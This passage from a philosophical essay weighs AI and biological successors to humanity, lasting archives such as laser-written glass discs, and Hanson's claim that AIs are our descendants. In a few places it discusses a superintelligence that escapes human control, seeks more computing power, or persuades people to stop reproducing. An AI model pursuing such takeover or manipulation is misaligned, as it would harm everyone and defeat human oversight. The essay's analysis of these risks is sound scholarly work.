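A reliable test for machine consciousness would help, but the proposed ones have serious limits. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner's test, which examines whether a machine thinks of itself as more than its physical parts and how it handles ideas such as reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies. Holding rituals or commemorating its dead might also be signs that a machine is conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it, and that a machine could pass without feeling anything.

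Asking an AI about souls and reincarnation is a weak test of whether it has experiences, because models have read a great deal of human writing on these subjects. The test would be far more informative for a machine that had never encountered human descriptions of experience. But a successor meant to carry on human culture needs to know works such as *Hamlet* and the Psalms, so the machines best prepared to inherit from us are the hardest to test. Engineers might get around this by building a second version of each design without exposing it to such writing, and testing that version instead.

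### Surviving your own extinction

If a person could become her machine successor, the machines might save some people as well as some of humanity's value. Erler shows that this could happen even without consciousness, provided that an unfeeling machine could continue a person's chain of beliefs and memories, and that this continuity was enough to make it the same person. If some of the good things in life don't require experience either, people could still have them after their species had died out, and so "survive human extinction". Erler finds these assumptions disputable and not fully persuasive.

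The idea is easier to accept if the successors are conscious. Erler calls an extinction "benign" if humanity disappears but the individuals who made it up survive as members of a new species, and "malignant" if it kills them, as an ordinary extinction does. A benign extinction would still be terminal in Torres's sense, because *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but it might not involve any deaths.

Copying makes the preservation argument less comforting. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine robots gradually replacing some people, then helping the last survivors find suitable copies of themselves before they die. Suppose a woman of eighty meets her robot copy, and they both remember her wedding. They can't both be her, since there are two of them, and she will still die in the hospital next week. Parfit argued that in cases like this we should stop asking which one is really her, because what matters is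 psychological continuity, which the robot has. Some people would find that a relief, while others would feel that she had trained her replacement.

People who warn that AI may wipe us out seldom say exactly who "we" are. Sauchelli asks whether an AI could be one of *us* even if it had never been a particular person. He thinks the answer depends on what kind of thing a human being is, and compares two theories.

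*Animalism* holds that each of us is a biological organism. On this theory, a silicon machine can never be one of us, though animalists can stretch the theory to include later species that descend from ours in the right way. The *psychological approach* holds that each of us is a mind, which depends on a body but is not the same thing as one. Many people are drawn to this view when they imagine a brain transplant. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories and character went with it, you would probably think that you had changed bodies, not that somebody else had acquired your memories.

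Under a mind-based theory, if the kind of mental life that makes us who we are can occur only in living tissue, hybrids might be some of us but silicon machines could not. If it can occur in any system with the right organisation, as *functionalism* holds, silicon machines might qualify too. Sauchelli suggests that we could then think of superintelligent ones as our "exceptionally gifted brethren".

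Sauchelli's most useful example lies between the two. The environment deteriorates, and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with machinery. They may later decide to return to biological bodies. Sauchelli says an animalist would have to call this the extinction of humanity even if every operation succeeded, because the original organisms would no longer exist. He suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree. They would see the operations as a rescue that made successors unnecessary.

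But being one of us does not make a machine a good heir. A conscious superintelligence that murdered everybody else could also satisfy a functionalist definition of "us". Sauchelli allows that such a takeover might be a catastrophe without being the extinction of all of us. He has more sympathetic cases too, such as machines that tried to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster and failed. The machines in the two cases could have the same kind of mind and differ only in what they had done with it. (The psychological approach also has the odd result that an event which erased everyone's memories could count as an existential disaster even if nobody died.)

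### Spending on prevention or on heirs

Erler raises the worry that money spent on heirs could have gone towards preventing human extinction. He also gives a good answer, which is that nobody can be certain of preventing extinction for ever, so it could be irresponsible to have no plan for failure. Lavazza and Vilaça agree and say that people can work on prevention and heirs at the same time. In their original article, they argue that even a superintelligent AI might not save us, because climate change may eventually become impossible to reverse quickly enough, and some virus may have no vaccine.

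People can work on both, but each pound can go to only one of them. Vilaça has accepted that attention is limited in a similar way. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025), he and the philosopher Nicholas Agar borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". They think films such as *Terminator* make us worry too much about a hostile superintelligence and too little about climate change, much as people care more about Siberian tigers than about an endangered blind mole-rat. Robot heirs are at least as exciting as tigers, so if the pool is finite, a public fascinated by them might give less thought to carbon emissions.

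A calculation with invented numbers can compare spending on prevention with spending on successors. Suppose that a human future is worth 1, that there is a 10% risk of losing it, and that a government can spend its single budget on either option. Prevention would lower the risk to 9%, a gain of 0.01. Successors would take over only if humanity died out, so their gain would be 0.10 × *f* × *s*, where *s* is the chance that they work when needed and *f* is the fraction of the human future's value that they keep. The two options are equally good when *f* × *s* is 0.10, for example if the successors have a 50% chance of working and keep 20% of the value.

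The fraction *f* depends mainly on whether the successors are conscious. In the table, *s* is always 50%. The successors that are not conscious have a 5% chance of restarting conscious life as valuable as ours, and no value otherwise. The conscious successors would keep 60% of the value.

| Successors | *f* | *f* × *s* | Gain | Gain from prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
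| 30% likely to be conscious, otherwise worth nothing | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Certainly conscious | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

On these figures, unfeeling successors are a poor use of the money. Even if they were certain to work, they would add only 0.005, half as much as prevention. Conscious successors would be worth three times as much as prevention. Erler's worry about resources is therefore closely connected to his objection about consciousness.

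The result also depends on how much prevention can still achieve. Here it removes a tenth of the risk, so *f* × *s* must be more than a tenth for successors to be the better use of the budget. If the risk were 90% and the same budget could reduce it only to 89%, prevention would remove a ninetieth of the risk, and *f* × *s* would need to exceed only about 0.011. If prevention could do nothing, any successors with positive value would be worth building. Lavazza and Vilaça had that situation in mind, and their conclusion does not carry over to a time when prevention still works well.

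Their reply that we can do both is strongest if the first part of the budget achieves most of the reduction in risk. Suppose that half the money would cut the risk from 10% to 9.2%, and the other half would cut it to 9%. The second half gains only 0.002. If it could instead buy successors with an *f* × *s* of 0.05, it would gain 0.0046 (0.092 × 0.05), and the government should divide its budget. In practice, nobody has any idea what these numbers are.

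The calculation also leaves out the eight billion people who would die. Prevention gives them a better chance of living, while successors don't help them unless people can survive as machines. If we count those deaths as an additional loss of 0.5, prevention gains 0.015, and successors need an *f* × *s* of 0.15 to match it.

### What if the threat is an AI?

AI successors are not much use as insurance against human extinction if whatever destroys humanity can also destroy them. In their original article, Lavazza and Vilaça consider a superintelligent AI that escapes human control and wipes us out, and they offer two replies. If enough successors were ready in time, their network might be able to stop it. If they couldn't, the AI might itself be a kind of "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it. Lavazza and Vilaça compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel but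 had both good and bad descendants.

Erler points out a problem with the first answer. Successors that could protect themselves from a rogue superintelligence could presumably protect us as well. By the time people knew how to build such machines, they would have solved the problem of making AI safe, and this extinction would not happen. The argument has a small gap, because successors in a bunker might survive an attack they couldn't prevent. But they would then have to stay hidden from something much cleverer than they were.

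A rogue AI might also leave the successors alone. In a note that credits an anonymous reviewer, Lavazza and Vilaça distinguish an AI that tries to seize all the world's resources from one that destroys humanity, perhaps by accident, without seeking to take over every computer. Erler replies that the successors would be using computing power, which Bostrom argues almost any superintelligence would seek more of, whatever its final goal. He adds that an insurance policy that pays out only if the murderer allows it is unsatisfactory.

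The second answer is weaker. In the usual stories, the AI is an unconscious tool that pursues its assigned goal in a way we never intended. Erler cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that gives everyone cancer so that it can find a cure as fast as possible. We have little reason to expect such a system to have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir. The comparison with Cain doesn't help much, because Cain's descendants were human.

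In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça object to the word "rogue". They observe that nobody calls a disobedient cat a rogue, and that the word makes the machine sound like a conscious, dishonest person. Critics of their proposal tend to question that kind of resemblance to humans. Lavazza and Vilaça prefer to speak of an AI that no longer serves human interests. This wording is sensible, but it does not make such an AI less dangerous.

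They argue more convincingly that an AI built to prevent extinction could go wrong and make the threat worse. But safety is probably a bigger problem for their plan than for Erler's, because an independent population of machines seems harder to keep safe than an obedient tool.

The rogue-AI objection reduces the value of the insurance but doesn't defeat the proposal, because humanity could die out in other ways. Suppose AI accounts for four of the ten percentage points of risk, and successors would be useless in those cases. They could then help only with the other six, so *f* × *s* would have to be about 0.17, not 0.10, to match prevention.

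### Glannon and the freedom to fall

Walter Glannon's commentary instead questions whether the idea of a *better* successor makes sense. According to Lavazza and Vilaça's reply, he asks whether creating such beings could produce value at all, and whether algorithms that reliably made the right rational and moral decisions would make the successors superior to fallible humans or leave them without the "freedom to fall".

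In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made humans able to stand but free to fall. The philosopher John Harris has used that phrase to argue against altering people's brains to make them moral, because choosing well means little if you could not have chosen badly.

Lavazza and Vilaça had partly anticipated this objection. Changing a living person's brain takes away options she had before. A robot that had never learned antisocial behaviour, they suggest, would have lost nothing except in comparison with humans who no longer existed. This reply addresses the complaint about harm to the robots but not Harris's point about credit, since a robot that could never have been cruel would deserve little credit for being kind.

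In the later reply, Lavazza and Vilaça say that the successors would not be infallible anyway, since nobody could predict how they would behave on a planet where no human could live. The original article mentions that the successors might compete for scarce energy and become aggressive. So they would probably be free to do wrong and could deserve credit for behaving well, but their makers could not promise good behavior.

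Glannon's doubts led Lavazza and Vilaça to concede that machine learning cannot guarantee much better successors. They add that if the successors were completely different from us, human ideas of right and wrong would not apply to them, so we could not call them better.

This seems too strong. Crocodiles have no duties, but we can still say that a world in which they suffered less would be better. Similarly, we could judge how well the successors' lives went even if we could not judge their conduct. That would not help much if the successors felt nothing, because we would then have little besides their conduct to judge. Lavazza and Vilaça hope in any case for successors that share some of our values and goals, in forms we may not yet be able to imagine.

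### Torres's three positions and Vilaça's response

The disputes so far rest on the assumption that the end of humanity would be a loss that somebody should try to make up for. Of the positions Torres distinguishes, only further-loss views count it as a loss in itself. On equivalence views, it is bad only because of harm along the way, and pro-extinctionists would prefer a world without us.

Torres illustrates the differences with a scenario in which a superintelligent AI persuades everyone that being born is always a harm, so people stop having children and the species dies out over 120 years. If the AI used good arguments and no coercion, an equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection. Someone who holds a further-loss view would call it a colossal tragedy, and most pro-extinctionists would be delighted. If the AI instead killed everyone violently, nearly all of them would agree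 that the killing was terrible, but they would still disagree about the empty world that followed.

Some people would not call it human extinction if AI replaced us. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres points out that, on this definition, a superintelligence that qualified as a descendant could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without making humanity extinct. The event would be "more like genocide than omnicide". Torres also suggests that some versions of transhumanism and longtermism might count as pro-extinctionist, because their supporters may want a new species to replace ours.

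Lavazza and Vilaça's argument depends on a further-loss view, because they want to save value that the world would otherwise lack after humans are gone. The table applies the three positions to a case where an environmental disaster has already made human extinction unavoidable.

| Position | An empty world afterwards | Unfeeling successors | Conscious successors with good lives |
|---|---|---|---|
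| Equivalence | Not bad in itself | Make up for nothing | Make up for nothing |
| Further-loss | Bad | Might make up for a little | Might make up for a lot |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than humanity continuing | Harmless if they stay unfeeling | Might bring back what was wrong with life |

A pro-extinctionist who worries about suffering would reverse Erler's advice, because the successors would be safe only as long as they felt nothing and never restarted conscious life. On further-loss views, the answer depends on what the loss is. Torres quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who thought extinction would make the dead die a second time, because nobody would be left to remember that they had lived. Machines that kept our records and cared about them might prevent this second death. They could do less for someone who regrets the lost happiness, unless they were happy themselves.

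Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist, and this position leaves one modest reason to build successors. Torres argues that going extinct may involve a special kind of misery, because the last generation could not tell each other, as people do in hard times, that it isn't the end of the world. If some of them found comfort in the machines, they would suffer less, and on an equivalence view that would count.

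Vilaça responded in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics* in March 2026 with three "warning signs". The first is that Torres claims bioethicists have not examined the subject adequately and philosophers lack a robust framework for it, but does not review enough of the literature to show this. Vilaça found 259 results on Google Scholar for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework". This is very weak evidence, since academics use the second phrase all the time, and he accepts that some results may be irrelevant. But he is right that anyone who says a field lacks something has to show that they have looked. He also complains that Torres generalises about transhumanists from two texts by Bostrom.

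Vilaça's second warning concerns Torres's request that readers imagine several superintelligences with extraordinary powers, which Vilaça thinks risks giving an exciting threat more attention than the evidence supports. This is a fair warning about priorities, but it barely weakens the classification, because Torres is openly sceptical that such an AI is likely and uses the scenarios only to separate the three positions. Lavazza and Vilaça's own proposal also began with a hypothetical disaster and a character from a novel.

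The last warning concerns "digital eugenics", a charge Torres makes in a footnote using the physicist Max Tegmark's term. Vilaça quotes another piece in which Torres says that digital eugenicists "want to do away with biology altogether". Vilaça and Lavazza never argued for that, so the definition does not fit them. Lavazza was one of the two reviewers of Torres's paper, though the journal notes that reviewing an article does not mean approving of it.

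The comparison with eugenics still has some merit. Eugenicists wanted to decide what sort of people should make up the next generation, and Lavazza and Vilaça discuss which human traits the successors should have. They ask whether to copy only young people, and whether to leave out criminals, if there are too few robots to copy everyone. They don't propose sterilising or killing anyone, the practices that made eugenics monstrous. But a prisoner who learned that the authorities had judged him unfit to have a successor might take little comfort from that difference.

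## AI heirs, biological heirs or a lasting record

An archive could include the prisoner. According to the University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024), the largest glass discs its scientists make can store 360 terabytes. A human genome has about three billion letters, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits a letter. One disc could therefore hold the genomes of nearly half a million people, and about 17,000 discs could hold everybody's. By contrast, Lavazza and Vilaça think it unlikely that anyone could build billions of robots. A genome is much less than a person, and a disc cannot do anything. But a disc also needs no electricity and cannot turn against its makers, which raises the question of what a living or thinking heir would add to a good enough record.

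### Records people have already made

The best-known lasting record of humanity is aboard spacecraft that have left the solar system. In the 1970s, NASA put plaques on its Pioneer probes showing a man, a woman and directions to where the craft had come from. It then put a golden record on each of the two Voyager probes. The record holds 115 images as well as sounds and music, according to The Debrief's *AI avatars*.

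In *Estate Planning for Humanity*, the entrepreneur and brain researcher Jeff Hawkins points out that the probes would need tens of thousands of years to reach another star, and that probably nobody will ever find them, because they are tiny and space is vast. He still takes comfort in them because, if the solar system blew up tomorrow, they would be the only physical evidence that there had been life on Earth.

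Peter Kazansky's group at Southampton began by storing texts in glass. Laser Focus World's *Ultrafast-laser writing in quartz produces data storage that lasts billions of years* (2016) lists the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Newton's *Opticks*, Magna Carta and the King James Bible among them. Kazansky said the technology could "secure the last evidence of our civilization". An ultrafast laser makes tiny pits inside the glass, each containing a pattern that alters light passing through it. Each pit's position gives three dimensions of information, and the direction and strength of its effect on the light give two more, so the group calls the method "5D".

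In 2024, the group announced a disc containing a full human genome, after sequencing each letter 150 times to make sure it was right. Technology Networks' *5D memory crystal could preserve human DNA for billions of years* explains that four directions of the pattern stand for the four letters of DNA. The disc combines data from a public reference genome with the DNA of Kazansky, a professor of optoelectronics, so any humans restored from it may carry some of his DNA.

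The disc sits in the Memory of Mankind archive, a time capsule in a salt cave in Hallstatt, Austria. A picture key above the data is meant for a finder who shares no language with us. It shows hydrogen, oxygen, carbon and nitrogen, then the four DNA bases, the double helix, and how genes fit into a chromosome that could go into a cell.

Kazansky's team hopes the disc could be a blueprint for bringing humans back from extinction. The university admits that nobody can yet create a human, an animal or a plant from genetic information alone. The nearest achievement it mentions is Craig Venter's synthetic bacterium of 2010, and Kazansky says such work puts the synthetic DNA into an existing cell. After human extinction, a finder would presumably also have to supply a suitable cell and a substitute for a womb. The finder would then have to raise the baby and teach her a language, since her genome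 doesn't contain one.

### Testing for 300 quintillion years

Guinness World Records' *Most durable digital storage medium* gives the lifetime of the Southampton glass as 300 quintillion years at room temperature, more than 20 billion times the age of the universe.

The figure comes from accelerated ageing, which the group describes in *Eternal 5D data storage via ultrafast-laser writing in glass*. Heat makes the patterns in the glass fade faster. The researchers measured the rate of decay and fitted it to the Arrhenius equation, which describes how many processes speed up as they get hotter:

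lifetime = C × e^(B/T)

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and *C* and *B* are constants that the experimenters measure. A graph of the logarithm of the lifetime against 1/*T* is a straight line. The experimenters can therefore measure part of the line at temperatures where the patterns fade quickly, then extend it to temperatures where the patterns last too long to watch them fade.

The line gives a lifetime of 3 × 10²⁰ years at 30°C, give or take a factor of ten, and one close to the age of the universe at 189°C. From these two figures, *B* must be about 21,000 kelvin. The same line then gives a lifetime of only a day and a half at 1,000°C, so it is easy to see how a test of reasonable length can produce such an enormous number. (It also suggests that the disc would survive a house fire but not a month in a furnace, although the university says that it withstands temperatures of up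 to 1,000°C.)

An extrapolation this long could be badly wrong, but the error would make little practical difference. If the line still passed through a day and a half at 1,000°C but *B* were 10% smaller, the lifetime at 30°C would fall to about 1.5 quintillion years. If *B* were half as large, the lifetime would be about a billion years.

The more serious limitation is that the test covers only the fading of the patterns, not the risk that a mountain will crush the disc or that the disc will sink into the Earth's mantle. The Sun will boil away the oceans long before the patterns fade, and no salt mine will last for quintillions of years.

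In *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, Microsoft researchers make a more modest claim for a related technology. Their ageing tests on cheaper borosilicate glass suggest a lifetime of more than 10,000 years. That should be long enough for a bank's archives, but not for a record meant for a species that has yet to evolve.

### Finding a reader

Suppose there is a 1% chance in any period of 100 million years that someone able to find and read the record will appear. A record that lasts 10,000 years then has about a one-in-a-million chance of ever being read, while one that lasts a billion years has almost a 10% chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why anybody would want a record to last that long.

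Hawkins makes a similar point about life elsewhere. If the galaxy has been able to support intelligent life for ten billion years, and we last for ten thousand, it is as though we went to a six-hour party and stayed for a fiftieth of a second. We would probably see an empty room even if many other guests came that evening. He suggests leaving a calling card by putting objects in orbit that block some of the Sun's light in a pattern nature would not produce. Astronomers elsewhere could notice it millions of years after we had gone.

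Hawkins would make the record by copying something like Wikipedia to a set of satellites orbiting the Sun. People could add new material but not erase the old. He expects the satellites' electronics to fail soon after we die out, so a finder would have to fetch a satellite and work out how to extract the data.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, prefer to bury the archive under the lunar surface and mark it with a large geometric figure of trenches or small craters. They want it to include an account of how humanity was destroyed, if possible with a recording that runs until the end. Such an account could help the next civilisation avoid the same fate, and that civilisation might even reconstruct us.

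Whoever finds the record must also recognise what it is and be able to read it. Smithsonian Magazine's *In case humans go extinct, this memory crystal will store our genome* quotes Thomas Heinis, a data researcher at Imperial College London, who called the Southampton work "super impressive" but asked how anyone in the distant future would know how to build a device to read it. The picture key explains what is on the disc, but it cannot help a finder who does not realise that the disc contains anything, or who takes it for jewellery.

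### Does having existed need a monument?

Perhaps it should not matter to us whether anyone finds the disc. In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004), the philosopher Brooke Alan Trisel argues that what people do can be worthwhile even if humanity ends and every trace of it disappears.

Trisel says that whether an effort is pointless depends on its goal. People graduate, marry, travel and write books within their own lifetimes, so the end of humanity long afterwards cannot make those efforts fail. A writer who wants readers for thousands of years would fail if humanity died out in six months, but Trisel thinks that goal was unrealistic anyway. He compares wanting to leave an everlasting trace to wanting to jump to the Moon, which nobody is distressed about being unable to do.

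Trisel thinks people despair about the end of everything because they have raised their standard without noticing. In his youth, Tolstoy judged his work by whether he was making progress. Later he felt that it was all for nothing because it would one day be forgotten. His work was no worse, but he now wanted it to last for ever.

Trisel shows how odd this standard is by describing a girl who has fallen down a well and is screaming in pain. Her father hears that humanity will die out in two weeks and says there is no point in helping her. Everybody else would be disgusted and pull her out. The example is good but easy, because relieving pain is worthwhile even if humanity has no future. Scheffler also made an exception for pain relief, but thought many other activities would seem less worthwhile. Trisel concedes that medical researchers who were halfway to a vaccine might think their work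 had been wasted if nobody could finish it.

His other main argument is close to Kahane's point about Mozart. Achievements are events, and nobody can undo an event, so our existence needs no monument to make it real. Trisel notes the disadvantage that our crimes are just as permanent.

He is right that a record adds nothing to the fact that we existed, but it preserves knowledge of what happened, which can otherwise be lost. Somebody once told the first joke, for example, and many of us would like to hear it, but nobody knows it now. The benefit goes to those who find the record. Hawkins gives a similar reason for making one when he asks us to imagine how excited we would be to discover a time capsule from an earlier species.

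Trisel doubts that our motives are so generous. He imagines future people who despise our art and philosophy, destroy it all and pretend that we never existed, but rely on medicines that we invented. He suspects that we would no longer want them to last as long as possible, and concludes that people who long for posterity mostly want admiration. He may be right about some writers. But if a chemist's drug was saving millions of lives and others had taken the credit, she might be annoyed, but it would be strange if she no longer cared whether the patients lived. An unsigned warning on the Moon about whatever killed us would also be useful.

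### The record test

Nobody seems to have argued in print that humanity should leave an indestructible record instead of AI successors. Comparing the two is still a useful test of why people want successors.

A hypothetical indestructible disc contains every book, film, song and genome, and a lifetime of recordings of each person. It also holds the stories, images, sounds and smells that Lavazza and Vilaça would give a robot copy of somebody as her memories. If preserving the human story means only that its content endures, the disc would do this just as well as a population of AI heirs who know everything on it.

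A lasting record probably preserves our history better than heirs would, because minds change what they keep. A family recipe left in a drawer will be the same in a hundred years, but the ingredients will change if it passes from mother to son to granddaughter. Mariana Meneses, in *Ancient Civilizations of The Future*, warns that AI which interprets our records may also alter them, and gives the example of two different AI-generated Mona Lisas that came from the same prompt. Machines might also rewrite human history for their own reasons, which a disc cannot do.

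Anyone who still prefers the heirs must therefore want something more than preservation.

Many people would say that a story needs a reader. An AI heir would be there from the start, while the disc might sit for 50 million years without anyone finding it. *AI avatars* suggests sending an AI system into space to represent humanity, instead of images and music on a record. A system that could explain itself would answer much of Heinis's objection. But Hawkins says that electronics will not work for even a hundred years without maintenance, so the avatar would probably stop working before it met anyone. And if a reader has to understand and enjoy what she reads, a machine that felt nothing would not count as a reader, even if it could search the whole library.

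Others want new experiences to continue, with somebody to hear the music and perhaps write better music. This is a strong reason to prefer conscious heirs to a disc, but the aim is to add to human history rather than to preserve it. Unfeeling heirs could not enjoy the music, and they could not provide a more reliable archive than a disc.

They could continue some projects, however. The vaccine would be no use without people to vaccinate, but Trisel observes that some people's goals do not revolve around humans at all. If a pandemic had killed us and spared the rhinos, an unfeeling machine that protected the last rhinos from disease would be doing something worthwhile, because the rhinos could feel. No disc could do that. This is probably the best case for unfeeling successors that does not rely on their creating new conscious life, though it fails in Lavazza and Vilaça's main scenario, where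 the rhinos are dead too. (The philosopher Paul Taylor, whom Trisel quotes, expected that the rest of life on Earth would do better without us, so the machines might not have much to do.)

The remaining reason is descent. A person may want the future to belong to someone who came from us, and a record alone would not satisfy that wish. A disc of genomes would satisfy it only if somebody used it to create descendants, and people disagree about whether AI could satisfy it at all.

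### Are the machines witnesses?

Lavazza and Vilaça say that even unfeeling successors would be "active witnesses" to the valuable things humans had done, which gives them an answer to the record test.

A woman who witnesses a car crash sees it, remembers it and can tell a court about it. A dashboard camera may provide better evidence, but we wouldn't normally say it witnessed the crash, because it wasn't aware of anything. An unfeeling successor seems to be like the camera, able to record events without witnessing them. If there were no conscious beings left, there would also be no one to understand the record.

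The word "active" matters because the successors, unlike a disc, could repair damaged copies, notice that two accounts of a battle disagree, and teach English to a visitor. Lavazza and Vilaça also say that human heritage would remain "inscribed" in each robot, so human culture would continue to affect the machines' society. But a culture can have effects without being appreciated. For example, the routes Roman surveyors chose still affect British traffic, which does little to honour the Romans.

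Trisel objected to machine appreciation twenty years earlier. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had suggested that intelligent machines might carry human values into the very distant future. Trisel imagines that we program machines to recite our writings and then clap. He thinks we would be clapping for ourselves, and doubts that this would satisfy anyone who wanted appreciation from others.

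One might reply that parents also arrange for their children to love things. If a girl's father takes her to concerts every month, he is partly responsible for her love of Schubert, but it is still *her* love. That seems to be because she feels it and might have grown up to hate Schubert. The successors Lavazza and Vilaça describe would learn for themselves and have some freedom, so they too might lose interest in Schubert. If their makers guaranteed that they would love his music, that love would mean very little, but without a guarantee it might not last.

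The witness claim is more convincing if conscious beings will exist later. The successors would then serve as guides for them. Suppose a finder has a 10% chance of understanding a disc left without a guide and a 90% chance with a guide's help. If people could leave only one of the two, and the disc was sure to survive, the guide would be the better choice as long as it had more than an 11% chance of still working when the finder arrived. That might be possible if the finder arrives in a thousand years, but it is much harder to believe for one arriving in 50 million years, and people would then do better to leave the disc.

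### Descendants by evolution and by design

Biological heirs would inherit brains that already produce experience, so there would be no doubt that someone is there to experience the world. Each generation would also know the next, but the heirs might not stay much like us.

Ordinary evolution is the slowest route. Genetic Literacy Project's *What will humans be like generations from now in a world transformed* (2025) warns that it could diminish some of our most cherished traits, and that AI may influence its direction. For example, if people get used to artificial companions, their distant descendants might feel less lonely without other humans and become more solitary. They would still be fully our descendants, but they might no longer care about social parts of our culture such as weddings, football and most novels.

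Genetic engineering could produce a new species much faster, and it raises a biological version of Shiller's argument. Jon Rueda's *Genetic Enhancement, Human Extinction, and the Best Interests of Posthumanity* (2022) examines the principle that enhancement should aim at a posthuman life substantially better than ours. On that principle, human extinction might be in posthumanity's interests. Rueda considers the principle unattractive, and Lavazza and Vilaça cite him when they distance themselves from creating posthumans for their own sake.

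Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) opposes radical enhancement, which would raise our abilities far beyond what humans can now achieve. Agar thinks that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for humans but might not be valuable for other kinds of beings. If he is right, people who enhanced themselves enough could lose much of what made their lives worth living without feeling the loss. This is a reason not to become posthuman, but it does not show that posthuman lives would go badly for posthumans, and so does not show that a world of them would be worse than an empty one.

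Agar's view also makes it harder to prefer AI heirs on the grounds that they resemble us. An enhanced woman might no longer enjoy chess because every game was obvious to her, but she would probably still have had a childhood and a first kiss, while a machine might have had neither, even if it knew every love poem ever written.

The third kind of biological heir is an intelligent species that does not descend from us. Hawkins imagines that humanity dies out, other animals survive, and one of them becomes intelligent in 50 million years. He points out that small animals survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that some 60 million years later their descendants included us. Turchin and Denkenberger put the next civilisation around 100 million years away. Both numbers are guesses. Hawkins notes that advanced technology has appeared on Earth only once, so it may never appear again.

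These beings would be only very distantly related to us. If they descended from crows, our last common ancestor with them would have lived more than 300 million years ago. But they would very probably be conscious, and they could evolve without anyone solving the problem of machine consciousness, as long as people left the crows alive. Hawkins thinks that without a special effort, almost every document, film and recording will be gone within about a million years, so a lasting record would greatly increase what such a species could know about us.

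### Hanson's case that AIs are our descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, thinks people are wrong to take for granted that our biological descendants would be more like us than AI trained on human culture. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he goes further and calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants".

Hanson uses an unusual definition of your "genes", which he says are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. For at least the last ten thousand years, most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. People are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, love, friendship, art and respect for law, because they want AIs that can share their world. Those AIs will help to build the next ones and will tend to pass on the same tendencies. They therefore carry our genes in Hanson's sense, and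 he concludes that natural selection does not favour our fighting them.

Much of this depends on how "descendant" is defined. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a memetics blog, accuses Hanson of failing to make a basic distinction. Inheriting someone's DNA is certainly different from learning her habits. If learning were enough, a childless piano teacher with two hundred pupils would have two hundred descendants. She might like that description, but it would not settle who inherits her property. What natural selection favours is also a poor guide to what people should do, since by that standard everyone who uses contraception is making a mistake.

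As an analogy for AI, Hanson imagines someone who wants to forbid people to leave the Earth because space is larger and its inhabitants would one day dominate Earth's. He thinks this would be silly, since the people in space would be our descendants too. But he adds that some hostility might make sense for those who expect their own descendants to do less well in space than other people's. This exception weakens his argument about AI. Nobody's biological descendants will be as well suited as machines to a contest between possible minds, so the exception covers everyone who cares about biological descent.

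Hanson's claim about drift is stronger and does not need the definition. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter about the risks of advanced AI, he replaces the word "AI" with "descendant" and observes that the worry still makes sense, since descendants of any kind could be more powerful than we are and want different things. *AI fear is mostly fear of future* develops this point, describing a default future where descendants do not share our values even if nobody builds a dangerous AI. A Roman senator would be appalled by much of what his descendants believe about slavery and the gods after only about two thousand years.

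So the speed of change may matter more than what the heirs are made of. Suppose each 25-year human generation keeps 99.9% of the previous generation's resemblance to us. After 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations, 1.8% of the original resemblance would be left. Now suppose machines keep 99.99% at each redesign but redesign themselves every year. After the same period, less than 0.01% would be left. To match the biological descendants, the machines could lose no more than about 0.004% a year.

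Unlike families, machines could also keep a master copy and return to it. They might then still laugh at our jokes when our biological descendants no longer recognised them as jokes. But machines that could never change might not survive new conditions, so their makers would have to decide what to make permanent and what to let change.

Resemblance also has several parts, including culture and bodily experience. AI trained on our writing would start with an excellent knowledge of human culture but no human body, while our great-grandchildren will be born with human bodies and have to learn the culture. Biological descendants will probably still know hunger, sleep and aging long after they have forgotten Shakespeare, whereas a machine could keep quoting *King Lear* without ever having experienced old age. Hanson is right that descent does not guarantee resemblance, but he has not shown that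 AI would resemble us more.

In answers that Econlib (2016) printed, Hanson rated several futures from 0 to 10, warning that he was not an expert on values. He gave 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of brain emulations with a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans then died out a year later, he lowered the score to 4.9. Losing AI therefore lowers the score by 3 points, thirty times as much as losing biological humans. Someone who values biological descent for its own sake would probably want a penalty larger than a tenth of a point.

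### Comparing the heirs

The most capable heirs also need the most support to survive, which complicates the choice. Lavazza and Vilaça expect their robots to last indefinitely unless they break down, but in 2024 they believed that an AI that could supply all its own energy was still far off, unless it could build high-performance robots for itself. They also suggest limiting the robots' lifespan so that the robots would have to build replacements. Living things already replace themselves this way, and life has lasted for billions of years without outside maintenance. Any one species is much more fragile, and ordinary human descendants would be vulnerable to most of the things that could kill us.

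People do not have to choose only one heir. A disc costs so little compared with a population of robots that it would hardly compete with them for funding, and it would be useful to any other heir. Machines could check their memories against it, human survivors of a collapse could relearn medicine from it, and intelligent crows could learn who built the structures that humans left behind.

| Heir | Memory of humanity | Conscious life | Continued projects | Descent from us | Robustness |
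|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting record | Complete and unchanging, but useless without a reader | None | None | None, unless a finder restores humans from stored genomes | Very high for the glass, less certain for the place where it lies |
| Unfeeling AI | Detailed, though the machines may alter it | None, unless they create it | Those that need no human participants | Through culture only | Needs energy and repairs, but can adapt |
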